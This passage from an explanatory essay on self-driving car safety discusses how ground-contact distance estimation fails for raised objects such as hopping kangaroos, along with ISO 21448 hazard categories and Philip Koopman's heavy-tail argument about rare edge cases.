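An entry is more useful if its triggering condition describes the geometry rather than one object. The wording "lowest visible point above the road" covers a hopping kangaroo, a person on a pogo stick, a child on someone's hip and a load hanging from a crane, so the engineers have to check all of them. If they write "hopping kangaroo" instead, they may add kangaroo images to the training data and close the entry without checking the other cases.

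ISO 21448 also separates known hazardous situations from unknown ones, and sets developers the goal of reducing both. The hopping kangaroo became a known hazard when Volvo's engineers went to Australia. Anyone who draws the similar triangles could identify the hazard for all raised objects at once, without waiting for a car to meet each one.

The engineers must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which requires an estimate of how often cars meet raised objects. Fleet searches can provide this estimate, but it will be too low if they miss many of these objects. For example, a search for objects that appear to move at impossible speeds would miss every child who is being carried.

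### Too many rare cases, or one broken assumption

Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that developers can't deal with rare cases one by one. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. He compares collecting data to buying a million lottery tickets to learn the payouts, because the sample will probably contain no grand prize. Driving has a "heavy tail", meaning there are so many kinds of rare event that their combined risk is large even though each is unlikely.

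Some invented numbers show why this is discouraging. If there are 100,000 kinds of rare event and a car meets each kind once in ten billion kilometres, it meets some rare event every 100,000 kilometres. After the developers fix how the system handles 1,000 of these kinds, the car still meets one of the remaining kinds about every 101,000 kilometres.

Koopman adds that training a system on a rare case may not fix the problem. He cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, and speculates that unwanted behavior is hard to remove from systems trained end to end. Edwin Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, also thinks collecting every case is hopeless, according to Tech Brew. His hope is for systems that can reason about situations they haven't encountered.

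Robotaxi companies partly compensate with remote assistants, people who advise a car when its software is uncertain. They can't help with a hop because it lasts half a second, and Koopman notes that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene. The car also has to detect that it needs help, but the wrong distance looks like a normal reading.

One reply to Koopman is that some rare cases share a cause. A list of objects would count a kangaroo, a pogo rider and a hanging load as three cases, but the ground method gets their distances wrong for the same reason. If 500 of the 100,000 hypothetical kinds involve an object off the ground, no longer relying on the contact point would fix the distance error in all 500, including those nobody has thought of.

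The reply is convincing about the distance error, but it doesn't remove the heavy tail, because the other 99,500 kinds remain. Even with the right distance, the system has to recognise each object and respond to it correctly.

If developers try to correct these errors by adding thousands of images of jumping children, the network may learn only that jumping children are closer than they look. To check, they could leave kangaroos, carried children and hanging loads out of the training data and test the network on them. If the errors also shrink for these objects, the network has stopped depending on contact with the road. If they shrink only for jumping children, the developers have fixed one case and Koopman's objection still applies.
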